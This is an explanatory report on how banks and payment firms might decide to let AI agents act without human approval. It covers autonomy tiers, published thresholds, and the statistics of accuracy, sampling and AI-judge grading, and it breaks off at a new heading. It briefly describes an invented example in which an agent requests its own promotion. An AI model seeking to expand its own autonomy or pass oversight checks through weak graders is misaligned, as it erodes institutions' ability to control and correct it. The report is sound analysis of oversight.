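# When can a financial institution let an AI agent act without human approval? Accuracy thresholds, consecutive-transaction tests and risk-committee sign-off

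## What changes when an AI agent no longer needs human approval?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, such as writing to a ledger or releasing a payment. Banks, insurers and payment companies use agents for office work like fixing stuck payments, sorting fraud alerts and preparing loan files. An institution often starts an agent under supervision, where each action the agent proposes takes effect only after a person has checked and approved it. Later the institution has to decide whether the agent can do one kind of work without approval, and what evidence would justify that.

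Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "agent". Even the leading AI companies differ, with OpenAI stressing that agents accomplish tasks independently and Anthropic that the model directs its own process and tool use. For a bank, the important part is how an agent carries out a job. It gets a goal, breaks it into smaller steps, picks tools such as a database or a payment system, checks the results and revises its plan. Its mistakes can therefore put money in the wrong account, whereas a chatbot's mistakes only produce wrong text.

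### Repairing a payment

Payment repair is a good example because the work is dull, frequent and easy to picture. When a payment instruction doesn't have the right details in the right fields, the bank's software stops it and puts it in a queue for somebody to fix. Oracle's *Repair Queue*, a manual page for banking software, lists the usual reasons, including an invalid international account number, a missing or invalid bank code, and a beneficiary name that doesn't match. According to *Payment investigations*, a briefing from the New York bank BNY, about 5% of cross-border payments run into some kind of problem, and the manual work costs the industry more than $2 billion a year.

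Axios's *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported that BNY's AI agents had logins and human managers, and that payment remediation was one of their jobs. Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm* gives more detail, though it is a supplier's account of its own customer. BNY's first payment agent reads a vendor's address on a cross-border payment, uses a mapping service to determine whether "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code, and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. Microsoft reports that validations that used to take five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds. BNY deliberately kept the job narrow because a misrouted payment can freeze a billion-dollar transfer and a narrow job is easier to audit.

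In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a bank's payment-repair agent handles 2,000 rejected payment instructions a month. The agent reads each instruction, looks up the missing or invalid detail and proposes a correction. A clerk approves every correction before the payment goes out. The bank's error tolerance, the highest true error rate it will accept in this work, is 1%, or 20 wrong repairs a month. If each approval takes three minutes, the clerk spends 100 hours a month on approvals, well over half of a full-time job.

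### Supervised and autonomous operation

The clerk's bank is running its agent in *supervised operation*, where the agent proposes each material action and a person approves it before it takes effect. In *autonomous operation*, the agent acts within set limits without approval of each action, and people handle exceptions or check afterwards. *Promotion* is the decision to move a kind of work from supervised to autonomous operation, and *demotion* is the decision to move it back.

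Suppose the invented agent enters a valid bank code that belongs to the wrong bank. Under supervision, a clerk who notices the error rejects the proposed payment, and the bank loses only a few minutes. Once the agent no longer needs approval, the payment goes out, and the bank learns of the error from an angry customer, a returned payment or a later check of a sample. The agent is no less accurate than before, but the bank has removed the last point at which someone could easily stop the error, assuming the clerk was checking payments and not just clicking.

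Removing human approval matters more when nobody can undo the action. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, sort agent actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to reverse. (Hsu is a former acting head of the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.) Writing a case note is reversible, placing a hold on an account is partly reversible, and releasing a wire is irreversible. The researchers point out that, by this measure alone, an agent that reads files unsupervised is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. The hypothetical repair agent is at the high-risk end of the scale, because the money moves once it enters a correction.

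### Five tiers of autonomy

Hsu and colleagues also propose a scale of autonomy, adapted from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars and from similar work in aviation. Each tier defines what the agent does and what they call the fallback, which is who or what takes over when the agent cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback | Financial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests only; a person does the task | None needed, since the person is already doing the work | A research tool drafts a summary of an earnings call, and an analyst publishes it under their own name |
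| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | The person, all the time | A relationship manager asks for a draft email about a fee change, edits it and sends it |
| T2 | Works through a multi-step task within strict limits; a person approves every material action | The person, all the time | A loan agent pulls credit data, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses before each write to a system |
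| T3 | Handles the whole task within its limits and asks for help when it is unsure or hits a defined warning sign | A person, after the agent asks and hands over the case | A trade-surveillance agent closes low-scoring alerts with written reasons and escalates any that involve a restricted security or an unknown pattern |
| T4 | Acts within its limits with no approval at the time; software blocks anything outside them | The system itself, which drops into a tested safe state; a person hears about it afterwards | A card-fraud system approves or declines a purchase within milliseconds under pre-set rules |

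Supervised operation is T2. Promotion is the step from T2 to either T3 or T4, and those are quite different places to end up.

At T3 the hypothetical agent would repair and release most payments alone, and pass a case to the clerk when, for example, two bank codes both looked plausible. The bank still depends on a person, but that person sees only the unusual cases and starts each one without context. Hsu and colleagues place the risk of T3 in this handoff. At T4 nobody is waiting to take over, so the bank depends on software that blocks any payment outside the limits and stops the agent safely when something breaks.

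Hsu and colleagues argue that T4 can be safer than T3 if engineers have tested the safe state and the human fallback at T3 is unreliable. This is convincing for card fraud, where no person could respond in time, but less so for payment repair. The agent can safely leave an unsent payment in the queue, but once a payment has gone to the wrong bank, no safe state is available, and the agent may not detect the error. Hsu and colleagues keep their own example of a payment-exceptions agent at T2 and forbid it to move funds. So the invented bank is considering something bolder than either that example or the BNY payment agent that Microsoft describes.

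### What the permission covers

A bank needs much more evidence about an AI agent when the agent can make decisions itself, even if the underlying model is the same. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) gives the example of a credit agent. If the agent only summarizes an applicant's file, a human reviewer still makes the lending decision. If the agent can refuse the loan, the bank must later be able to explain that refusal to an auditor and show how the agent reached it.

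So an institution gives permission for a *task category*, a defined kind of work that it can promote or hold back separately. In the hypothetical bank, one category might be missing country codes on payments under a set value. Another might be mismatched beneficiary names, which are much harder to handle because a mismatch can be a typing error or a sign of fraud. The bank learns very little from a thousand correct country codes about how the agent will handle names. A value limit caps the financial loss from any one error, but doesn't make errors less likely.

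The permission also applies to only one deployed configuration. Hsu and colleagues assign the autonomy tier to the deployment, which they define as the model and its version, the software around it, its tools, its access rights, the environment it runs in, the person accountable for it and the period in which all this was in force. They do this because an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. A vendor's test results are useful evidence about the product, but they can't establish which of these risks the bank's own installation poses.

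A small configuration change can alter a decision. In one of Han's credit experiments, a routine model refresh moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to move it across the lending threshold. A vendor can make such an update without the bank changing anything. If the hypothetical bank stops requiring approval for its agent's actions in March and the vendor replaces the model in April, the clerk's months of approvals apply to a system the bank no longer runs.

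### Why institutions want the step

AI agents have spread quickly through finance. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 52% were actively adopting agentic AI. That figure includes the 29% that were only running pilots. The other 23% were at more mature stages, labelled "scaling" and "transforming". Adoption was higher among financial technology companies (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%).

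Firms volunteered for the survey and graded themselves, and many were small, so firms keen on AI are probably overrepresented. But the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cites a separate report by the chipmaker NVIDIA in which 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production, close to the 23% in the Centre's own survey. About a fifth of firms is a reasonable guess for the start of 2026. That figure doesn't show how many firms let agents act alone, because a person may still approve everything an agent in production does.

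*Where AI agents pay off*, by the consultancy McKinsey, puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running a customer-service agent in banking. Tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, account for 20 to 25%. Infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent are additional fixed costs. On these figures, halving the price of the model would cut the variable cost by 10 to 12.5%, while halving the cost of oversight would cut it by 35 to 37.5%. This is one consultancy's estimate for one kind of agent, and tasks like writing code use far more tokens, according to the same article, but it explains why a manager who wants a cheaper agent will look at the reviewers before the model.

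Some human review would remain after promotion. For customer onboarding at a bank, McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs. At that rate, the clerk at the hypothetical bank would still review 200 to 400 payments a month, which would take 10 to 20 hours at three minutes each, or longer if these are the hard ones. The bank would save 80 to 90 hours a month but accept up to 20 wrong repairs, most of which no person would see before the money moved.

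In the Cambridge survey, 55% of firms named the loss of human oversight as a risk. A larger share of traditional institutions (60%) than of regulators (42%) worried about it.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Institutions usually rely on some mix of three conditions to decide when an AI agent can act without human approval. An *accuracy threshold* requires the observed share of correct cases to reach a set figure, such as 99%. A *consecutive-transaction test* requires a set number of correct transactions in a row, and the count restarts after an error. *Risk-committee sign-off* requires approval from the board or executive body that accepts or refuses risk on the institution's behalf.

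The people involved work in different parts of the institution. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, expects banks to manage risk in three lines (*Operational risk*, 2026): the business unit runs the work and is responsible for its risks and controls, an independent risk function forms its own view and challenges the business unit, and independent assurance reviews them both. Internal audit normally provides that assurance, and the Institute of Internal Auditors reaffirmed internal audit's role as the independent third line in its *Statements of Position* in July 2026.

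In the hypothetical bank, the payments department is the business unit. It runs the agent, employs the clerk, keeps the record of approvals and stands to gain the 80 to 90 hours, so the people who collect the evidence for promoting the agent also want it promoted. The independent risk function is responsible for challenging their case before it reaches the risk committee. This is much easier if the bank wrote down the 1% tolerance before anyone counted the errors. The Basel Committee defines risk appetite as something a bank decides in advance. If the payments department picks a tolerance after seeing the agent's score, it will tend to pick one the agent has already met.

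## What criteria for promotion have been published, and what do banks disclose?

As of early December 2026, no bank, insurer or payment company appears to have published the accuracy rate or number of consecutive correct transactions its AI agents must reach before they can act without approval. None appears to have published a documented case of promoting an agent to that level, either. The available figures come from software vendors, analysts and researchers, none of whom has shown that agents that met them went on to perform well unsupervised.

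### Thresholds and scores

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives the most detailed thresholds. Its four levels are named after job titles. An Intern only observes, a Junior recommends actions for a person to approve, a Senior acts and notifies people afterwards, and a Principal runs its own domain. An agent therefore stops needing approval for each action when it is promoted from Junior to Senior. That promotion requires at least four weeks as a Junior, accuracy above 95%, no critical incidents, a penetration test (a simulated attack) and signatures from the agent's technical owner, the security team and the business owner. Promotion to Principal requires eight more weeks and accuracy above 99%.

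The hypothetical repair agent handles 2,000 cases a month, so a 95% threshold would permit almost 100 wrong repairs in the qualifying month, while the bank tolerates 20. The 99% threshold fits the bank's tolerance but applies a level too late, as does the risk committee's approval, which is required only for Principals. By then the agent would have been releasing payments alone for two months. Josh Woodruff, who wrote the framework and runs a company that sells help with it, gives no reasoning for the figures. In his one example, a healthcare IT team, people were still approving every action at the end.

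*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services, proposes a design that scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its latest 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each. An agent needs a score of 96 to enter the "Autonomous" tier, where people only audit its work afterwards.

An agent that gets seven of its 50 actions wrong, an error rate of 14%, can still qualify if it has full marks on everything else and the bank scores accuracy as the plain percentage of correct actions. Its total would be 0.25 × 86 + 75 = 96.5. It would complete 50 repairs in about half a working day. AWS caps the safety score when operators reject an agent's proposals, and seven rejections would lower the total to 93.7, but that only helps if somebody notices the errors. AWS sets a separate minimum for safety but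 none for accuracy, and offers its numbers as a starting template.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, recommends five work cycles before an agent enters the third of its four tiers and eight before the fourth, with an error rate below the tier's threshold and no critical errors. Unlike most other rules, it also requires someone to confirm that the checks at the next tier are feasible and that the bank has the resources for them, such as staff to sample payments afterwards.

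Vendors disagree on how accurate an agent must be. MightyBot, which sells AI agents, tells financial companies that 95% accuracy is not good enough and that they need at least 99%.

### IDC's six conditions

The market research firm IDC has a broader list. In IDC's *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026), an AI system must meet all six conditions at the same time before it acts alone on an activity:

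1. It has stayed above the accuracy thresholds on every metric that applies to that activity.
2. The record covers a "statistically significant" volume of real transactions, enough to rule out chance variation in performance.
3. During the measurement period, nobody had to correct an error of high or critical severity.
4. The organization has confirmed that the audit trail is intact for everything it measured.
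5. Every output comes with a rationale and a confidence indicator that a human reviewer can evaluate.
6. The proposal covers exactly the activity that the system has demonstrated, and nothing wider.

This is a sensible list, but a bank can't use it without supplying the numbers. The second condition calls for a significant volume of cases, but how many that takes depends on the error rate the bank wants to rule out. Five hundred cases without an error are enough to show that an agent errs less than 5% of the time, but too few to show that it errs less than 0.5% of the time. The third condition depends on what the bank calls severe. If sending money to the wrong bank counts, the hypothetical agent would fail in almost any month in which its error rate was exactly at the 1% tolerance.

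For vendor-risk scoring, IDC wants reviewers to agree with the system at least 98% of the time. For finance and accounting, it asks only for a low exception rate and no material errors over "a defined period". In its invented example, an agent handled 1,240 invoice exceptions in 90 days, and staff made low-value adjustments to 15 of them. The agent then requests its own promotion based on the resulting 98.8% agreement rate.

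### The Digital Apprentice rule

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), by Weber and Taneja of the AI company Pheo, adds a test of whether the agent is improving. The agent earns autonomy one skill at a time. For each skill, it first observes, then drafts in isolation, then proposes outputs for a person to approve, and finally acts alone.

To apply the rule, a bank divides the agent's outputs for one skill into windows of N consecutive outputs that don't overlap. The correction rate ρ for a window is the number of outputs that a person corrected, divided by N. Promotion then depends on four checks:

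- **Improvement:** the correction rate in the current window is lower than it was three windows earlier, or ρ(t) < ρ(t − 3).
- **Ceiling:** the current correction rate is no higher than a set maximum.
- **Quality score:** if the bank has a validated automatic scorer, a set proportion of outputs in the current window must reach a set mark. Without a scorer, the bank skips this check.
- **Authorisation:** a person approves the promotion, and the system records it. The agent can't promote itself, although it can lose autonomy automatically.

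Suppose the hypothetical bank sets N at 500, which gives four windows a month, and the ceiling at 1%. The clerk corrects 20 proposals in the first window (4.0%), 11 in the second (2.2%), 7 in the third (1.4%) and 5 in the fourth (1.0%). The fourth window's rate is lower than the rate three windows earlier and exactly at the ceiling, so the agent passes both checks. One more correction would have raised the rate to 1.2%, and the agent would have failed the ceiling check. The bank also wants 95% of outputs to score at least 0.8, and 480 of the 500 (96%) do. The agent now qualifies for promotion, but it isn't promoted until somebody signs off.

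An agent with no corrections in any window can never pass the improvement check, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. An agent with a steady correction rate of 0.8% would pass about 43% of the time because of random variation between windows. A bank could fix this by dropping the check once the rate is safely under the ceiling.

Weber and Taneja leave N and the ceiling for the user to set. Their pilot tested the quality of the agent's output, not the promotion rule. One AI model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, and another graded the answers on six qualities, such as whether they gave a realistic next step. After the researchers turned an expert's material into structured guidance, the average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957. It fell to 0.930 when the topics shifted, and a change of method brought it back to 0.957. These results may be informative about the drafting system,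 but they are not evidence that an agent that passes the four checks is safe to leave unsupervised.

### Comparison with human staff

A bank already accepts mistakes from its own employees, so it could promote an agent once it performs at least as well as they do. In *Evaluating AI agents in financial services*, Emma Martin recommends grading the agent on the scorecard that the bank's quality team uses for human staff. Martin is head of marketing at Gradient Labs, which sells customer-service agents to banks. She thinks the risk committee will want to know if the agent is "measurably better than the team we have today". She adds that customers grade failures by severity and sometimes set a higher bar for the agent than for people.

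At least one bank has used this criterion, according to its supplier. Gradient Labs' *The Largest-Known AI Agent Deployment In Banking* (2026) describes an unnamed European bank with around 10 million users that wanted the agent to match its human teams' quality before launch. Gradient Labs reports that the agent later scored 98% on quality assurance, better than the human agents.

Comparing the agent with unaided clerks is fair to the agent, but it can mislead a bank that has been running the agent under supervision. Suppose clerks who repair payments by hand get 2% wrong, or 40 of the hypothetical bank's 2,000 cases, and the agent alone gets 1.5% wrong, or 30. The agent's errors would still exceed the bank's tolerance of 20. The bank currently has a clerk checking the agent, and if the clerk catches half the errors, only 15 wrong payments go out. Promotion would double that number.

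### Are the figures derived or chosen?

| Rule | What it measures | Amount of evidence | Who authorises | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Accuracy above 95%, then 99%; no critical incidents | At least 4 weeks, then 8; no number of cases | Technical, security and business owners; risk committee for the top level only | Chosen |
| AWS | Weighted score; 96 for the top tier | Latest 50 actions | Software, from the score | Chosen, as a template |
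| *HAIF* | Error rate below a tier threshold; no critical errors | 5 cycles, then 8 | No named role; a validation function confirms the next tier's checks | Chosen, as a recommendation |
| IDC | Accuracy, agreement with reviewers, no severe corrections | "Statistically significant" volume | No named role | Chosen, where it gives any |
| Weber and Taneja | Correction rate, falling and under a ceiling | Windows of N outputs, compared across three windows | A person, on record | Three-window gap chosen; the user sets the rest |
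| Martin | Pass rate on the human scorecard, typically 95% or higher | 100 to 200 reviewed conversations | Risk, compliance, security and legal teams can each veto | The vendor's experience with customers |

No figure in the table is based on the losses a bank could bear. To set one that way, a bank would start with the error rate it can tolerate and calculate how many cases it needs to detect that rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running agents that write software, makes this calculation, called a power analysis, a condition of promotion. If the hypothetical agent handles only ten payments a month in a rare currency, it may never process enough of them to qualify for autonomy in that currency, even if it makes no errors.

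Several of the rules treat agreement with a reviewer as accuracy. The Cloud Security Alliance calls its 95% figure "accuracy" in one place and a "recommendation acceptance rate" in another. A reviewer can approve every proposal after fixing the same serious mistake in each, which gives a 100% approval rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore separates approvals without changes from approvals overall.

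IDC treats a falling rate of corrections as the best sign that an agent is ready, but Weber and Taneja admit that the rate also falls when reviewers stop looking closely. Corrections can also overstate errors. Microsoft reports that reviewers at BNY sent back some of the payment agent's responses because they were used to doing the work differently, not because the responses were wrong.

No standards body has settled any of this. Hsu and colleagues found no published standard even for describing what a deployed agent may do and how independently it may act. Progressive Trust, a draft specification posted at the IETF (an internet standards body), would use an agent's history to produce a recommendation about its authority and leave the decision to a person. According to the draft, nothing equivalent exists at the IETF, the international standards organization ISO or the US standards agency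 NIST.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a formal proposal, contains no figures but offers a useful definition of promotion. It requires promotion evidence for any change that lets through even one consequential request the old limits would have blocked. If the hypothetical bank raised its agent's value limit from $10,000 to $20,000, it would have to provide promotion evidence again, even though the agent and the task were the same.

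### What institutions disclose

BNY has disclosed more than most banks. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* counted more than 130 "digital employees", the bank's name for bundles of agents, up from 70 less than a year earlier. OpenAI, one of BNY's suppliers, says 20,000 of the bank's employees are building agents. According to Microsoft, an idea goes through sixteen steps of review boards, compliance gates and model risk evaluations before it becomes a working agent. Managers then monitor volumes, processing times, missed transactions and approval outcomes on a live dashboard. BNY therefore seems to collect the data needed for an accuracy threshold, but none of these accounts gives one.

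The accounts also differ on how independent the agents are. Axios reported that digital employees run "autonomously or semi-autonomously", and Forrester counts the payment-validation agents among BNY's "real autonomous agents". But Microsoft says the payment agent submits each corrected payment to a person, and another agent drafts answers to clients' questions about payments and queues them for a human manager. Microsoft's description is more specific, so the payment agent probably still works under supervision. Microsoft also reports that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. If that's right, BNY got a large benefit without removing human approval.

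The Singaporean bank DBS uses agents to prepare credit memos, the documents that bankers write when a company wants to borrow. The Asian Banker's *DBS deploys agentic AI in corporate credit* reports that DBS extended the system in August 2026 from a pilot of 150 users to about 1,500 relationship and credit risk managers. The agents complete more than 70 tasks and produce a first draft. After the expansion, bankers are still responsible for refining that draft.

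DBS announced in July 2026 that one of its virtual assistants, DBS Joy, now completes simple banking tasks for business clients. Computer Weekly's *DBS rewires operating models for AI reasoning era* reports that the bank expects its AI tools to evolve from copilot to autopilot, but gives no criteria for the change.

Hsu and colleagues report that the payment company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week after human review, and that JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo run their own platforms for building agents. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorgan Chase supported keeping records of who approved or supervised an agent, as well as "risk-based oversight". Risk-based oversight is a reasonable principle, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to let an agent act without approval.

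Infobae's *Los bancos reducen el trabajo manual con agentes de IA* (2026) covers a McKinsey report on an unnamed US bank whose agents cut manual work by 40 to 50% in one review process. The bank's software architects still gave final authorisation. McKinsey recommends that a person authorise every credit decision, fraud resolution and grant of privileged access, and that banks check samples of medium-risk work.

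In their last detailed survey, in 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that only 2% of AI uses at UK financial firms involved fully autonomous decision-making, according to Newsbeast's *Τράπεζες και Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The share has probably risen since, because the survey predates most of today's agents.

Banks may have thresholds that they keep private, because regulators and customers would ask questions every time an agent missed a published figure. But many banks may have none. Martin writes that a lot of risk committees are approving their first customer-facing agent and have no formal criteria yet.

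Martin's own guide contains the closest thing to a published account of a promotion. An unnamed US investing platform started a Gradient Labs agent on 50 email tickets a day, with people reviewing every conversation. When the pass rate held, the platform moved the agent up to 25% of its email traffic, then 50%, and reached 100% five weeks after the start without rolling back. Martin thinks a company knows how well its agent performs after 100 to 200 reviewed conversations, or two to four days at that starting volume. She doesn't say how many conversations failed or how serious the failures were. The reviewers were also grading emails, which a company can usually correct with a follow-up, unlike a payment to the wrong bank.

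## What does an accuracy of 99% show?

Suppose the clerk at the hypothetical bank checks 500 of the agent's repairs and finds 495 correct. The observed accuracy is 99%, so the observed error rate is 1%, exactly the bank's tolerance. But the bank wants to know the true error rate, the share of repairs the agent would get wrong over a very long run of similar payments. The bank can only estimate that rate from a sample, and another 500 payments might have contained two errors or nine.

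### The margin around 99%

A confidence interval gives the range of true error rates that are consistent with a sample. For 5 errors in 500 cases, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. At 2,000 payments a month, that is between 7 and 46 wrong repairs, compared with the 20 the bank tolerates.

Statisticians call this exact method the Clopper–Pearson interval. The upper end is 2.3% because an agent with that true error rate would have a 2.5% chance of making five or fewer errors in 500. The lower end is 0.3% because an agent with that true error rate would have a 2.5% chance of making five or more.

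As a formula, the chance of exactly k errors in n cases at a true error rate p is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. If the clerk finds x errors, the two ends of the interval solve these equations:

- **Upper end:** the sum of that expression from k = 0 to k = x equals 0.025.
- **Lower end:** the sum from k = x to k = n equals 0.025. If x is zero, the lower end is zero.

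In a spreadsheet, the upper end is BETA.INV(0.975, x + 1, n − x) and the lower end is BETA.INV(0.025, x, n − x + 1).

A bank deciding on promotion cares mostly about the upper end. If it puts the whole 5% on that side, it gets a one-sided upper confidence bound, which is the highest true error rate that the cases don't rule out. For 5 errors in 500 cases, this bound is 2.1%, still twice the tolerance.

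Many people use a quicker method, which takes the observed rate and adds or subtracts about two standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that this works with thousands of cases but gives unreliable intervals on small test sets. With 1 error in 100, it gives a range from about −1% to 3%, though an error rate can't be negative. The exact interval is 0.03% to 5.4%. With no errors, the quick method gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the agent never makes mistakes. So Martin's 100 to 200 reviewed conversations may be enough to spot a bad agent, but they can't distinguish a 1% error rate from a 3% one.

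Even the exact interval assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the agent will handle later. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Intervals are usually wider for the wider population, because a different set of test questions could have been easier or harder. If the hypothetical bank runs 100 test payments five times each, it has 500 results, but they cover only 100 different payments. Repeating the test more times would give a more precise estimate of the agent's accuracy on those 100 payments, but would add little information about its accuracy on next month's payments.

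### How often a weak agent qualifies

An agent with a true error rate of 2%, twice what the bank will accept, will sometimes score 99% accuracy by luck. The bank will then mistakenly let it act without human approval.

| Cases checked | Errors allowed at 99% | Exact 95% interval if the agent makes that many | Chance that the 2% agent qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 40% |
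| 500 | 5 | 0.3% to 2.3% | 7% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.6% to 1.5% | Less than 0.1% |

On 100 cases, the 2% agent makes no errors 13% of the time and exactly one error 27% of the time, so it passes 40% of the time. The result also depends on small details of the rule, such as the number of cases. On 99 cases, a single error gives an accuracy of 98.99%, so the agent passes only if it makes no errors, and its chance of passing falls to 14%, about a third of its chance on 100 cases.

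This assumes the bank tests once. If it checks the agent in fresh batches of 100 and promotes it the first time a batch reaches 99%, the agent with a 2% error rate has a 92% chance of qualifying within five batches. A bank should therefore fix the number of cases in advance or use a statistical test designed for repeated checks.

### What more cases do not fix

A larger sample shrinks the interval around the average. It doesn't help if the average is the wrong thing to measure.

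Suppose 1% of the rejected payments are fraudulent, or 20 a month. An agent that approves everything is right about the other 1,980 and scores 99%. It would also score 99% on two million payments with the same fraud rate. The bank would spot the problem only by measuring accuracy on the fraudulent payments separately, where the agent scores zero. Evidence on rare cases also builds up slowly. Even if an agent stopped all 20 fraudulent payments in a month, the bank could conclude with 95% confidence only that it stops at least 86% of fraud.

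Difficulty causes a similar problem. Say 95% of the payments are easy and the agent gets 99.8% of them right, while 5% are hard and it gets 84% of them right. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99.8% + 0.05 × 84%, or 99.0%. In a month of 2,000 payments, it makes about 4 errors on the 1,900 easy ones and 16 on the 100 hard ones. If a new client doubles the share of hard payments to 10%, the overall error rate rises from 1% to 1.8%, or about 36 wrong repairs a month, even though the agent is just as accurate on each type of payment.

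Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. If the agent misspells a payment reference, the recipient may struggle to match the money to an invoice, and someone has to send an email to sort it out. If it sends the payment to the wrong account, the money may never come back. An agent that misspells 20 references in 2,000 payments scores 99.0%, while one that misdirects 10 of 2,000 payments scores 99.5%. A 99.2% threshold would therefore reject the agent that misspells references and let the one that misdirects payments act without approval.

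### Who decides what counts as correct?

Accuracy measures how often the agent's repairs match what a checker judges to be right. In the hypothetical bank, the checker is the clerk. Elsewhere it might be an answer key, scoring software or another AI model, and any of these checkers can be wrong.

Answer keys can break the rules they are supposed to apply. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public tests in which AI systems apply written policies to individual cases. In a tax test, the program that produced the answer key had skipped an instruction to enter zero when a line came out negative. For one return, the key therefore listed a $387 refund, and the correct answer of $703 owed was marked wrong. Fixing that step changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key.

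Scoring software can be worse. In another tax test, the scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as roughly $26 million. When Xiao and Cai corrected the scorer and rescored the same responses, the share of responses it accepted rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

These mistakes made the systems look worse than they were, but a bank should worry more about mistakes that make a system look better than it is. In one test, an agent had to tell managers what their equipment would cost and whether the budget covered it. The scorer checked only the totals, so replies with the right total got full credit even when they were wrong about the budget. A bank would make the same mistake if its software checked that a repaired payment contained a valid bank code but not that the code belonged to the beneficiary's bank.

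How an institution looks for grading errors affects which ones it finds. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine supposed model errors on six tests. On the three tests drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 supposed errors came from faults in the question, the reference answer or the grading. But for those tests the physicists reviewed only questions where the grader had rejected all of a model's attempts, so they couldn't find wrong answers the grader had accepted.

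*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) covers agents that turn questions into database queries. After researchers corrected errors in the test material, an average of 16.4 results per agent changed from wrong to right, and 8.0 changed from right to wrong.

The hypothetical payments department wants the agent promoted, so it will dispute the 20 repairs that the clerk marked wrong but not the 1,980 marked right. This review can only raise the score, so the bank should have someone independent recheck a random sample of both groups.

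This matters more as the agent improves. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of theoretical physics, experts rechecked some of the cases where their own solutions disagreed with the answers of OpenAI's model Astra, and found subtle errors in the solutions. Once they had fixed these errors, Astra's answers proved correct. If 1% of the clerk's decisions are wrong, even a perfect agent will score only 99%. If a beneficiary name misleads both the agent and the clerk, their shared mistake will count as a correct answer.

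Experts sometimes disagree on the correct answer. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), annotators gave three grades to each of 1,200 AI answers, mostly to business and finance questions. All three grades were "correct", or all three "incorrect", for only 54% of the answers. The researchers dropped 14% of the answers as too ambiguous. A bank can't drop ambiguous payments from its queue, so it needs to decide before the test whether to count them as errors, as correct, or as cases the agent should have passed to a person.

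### When another AI model does the grading

Checking every repair by hand is expensive, so a second model often grades the first. As a result, labels described as human are often not entirely human. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that people supplied the reference labels for only 15 of the 54 directories in one of its own test sets, and a model tuned to match human scores labelled the other 39.

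Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 reference answers written by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, were wrong or reached the right result through bad reasoning. They also found that AI judges without a correct reference agreed well with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to questions it couldn't solve, using its own answer as the reference, its agreement with the experts fell to 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Today's models are much stronger, and a correct human-written reference largely fixed the problem. But if an agent mishandles an unusual payment, a judge built on a similar model may well miss the error.

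Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for how much an imperfect judge distorts accuracy. Let θ be the agent's true accuracy, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. The judge will then report an accuracy of:

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

If a judge accepts every correct repair but catches only half the wrong ones, the agent with a 2% error rate will have a reported accuracy of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 99%. The unacceptable agent then reaches the threshold on average, without any luck. Testing more cases would only make the bank more confident in the wrong number. A clerk who misses half the errors would have the same effect.

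If the bank knows how accurate the judge is, it can calculate the agent's true accuracy, θ, from the share of answers the judge marks correct, p: θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1). Here that gives 0.49 / 0.5, or 98%, which is the correct figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates q₀ and q₁ from a sample that people have also labelled.

A good agent makes few errors on which to test the judge. In 500 repairs that people have checked, the agent with a 2% error rate makes about ten. If the judge catches five of them, the 95% interval for q₀ runs from 19% to 81%, and the corrected error rate could be from 1.2% to 5.3%.

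The bank can't safely reuse the correction for a new agent, either. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's, where 0 means the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 means it always can. A bank that changes the model inside its agent should measure the judge again.

### Rules that ask for more than an average

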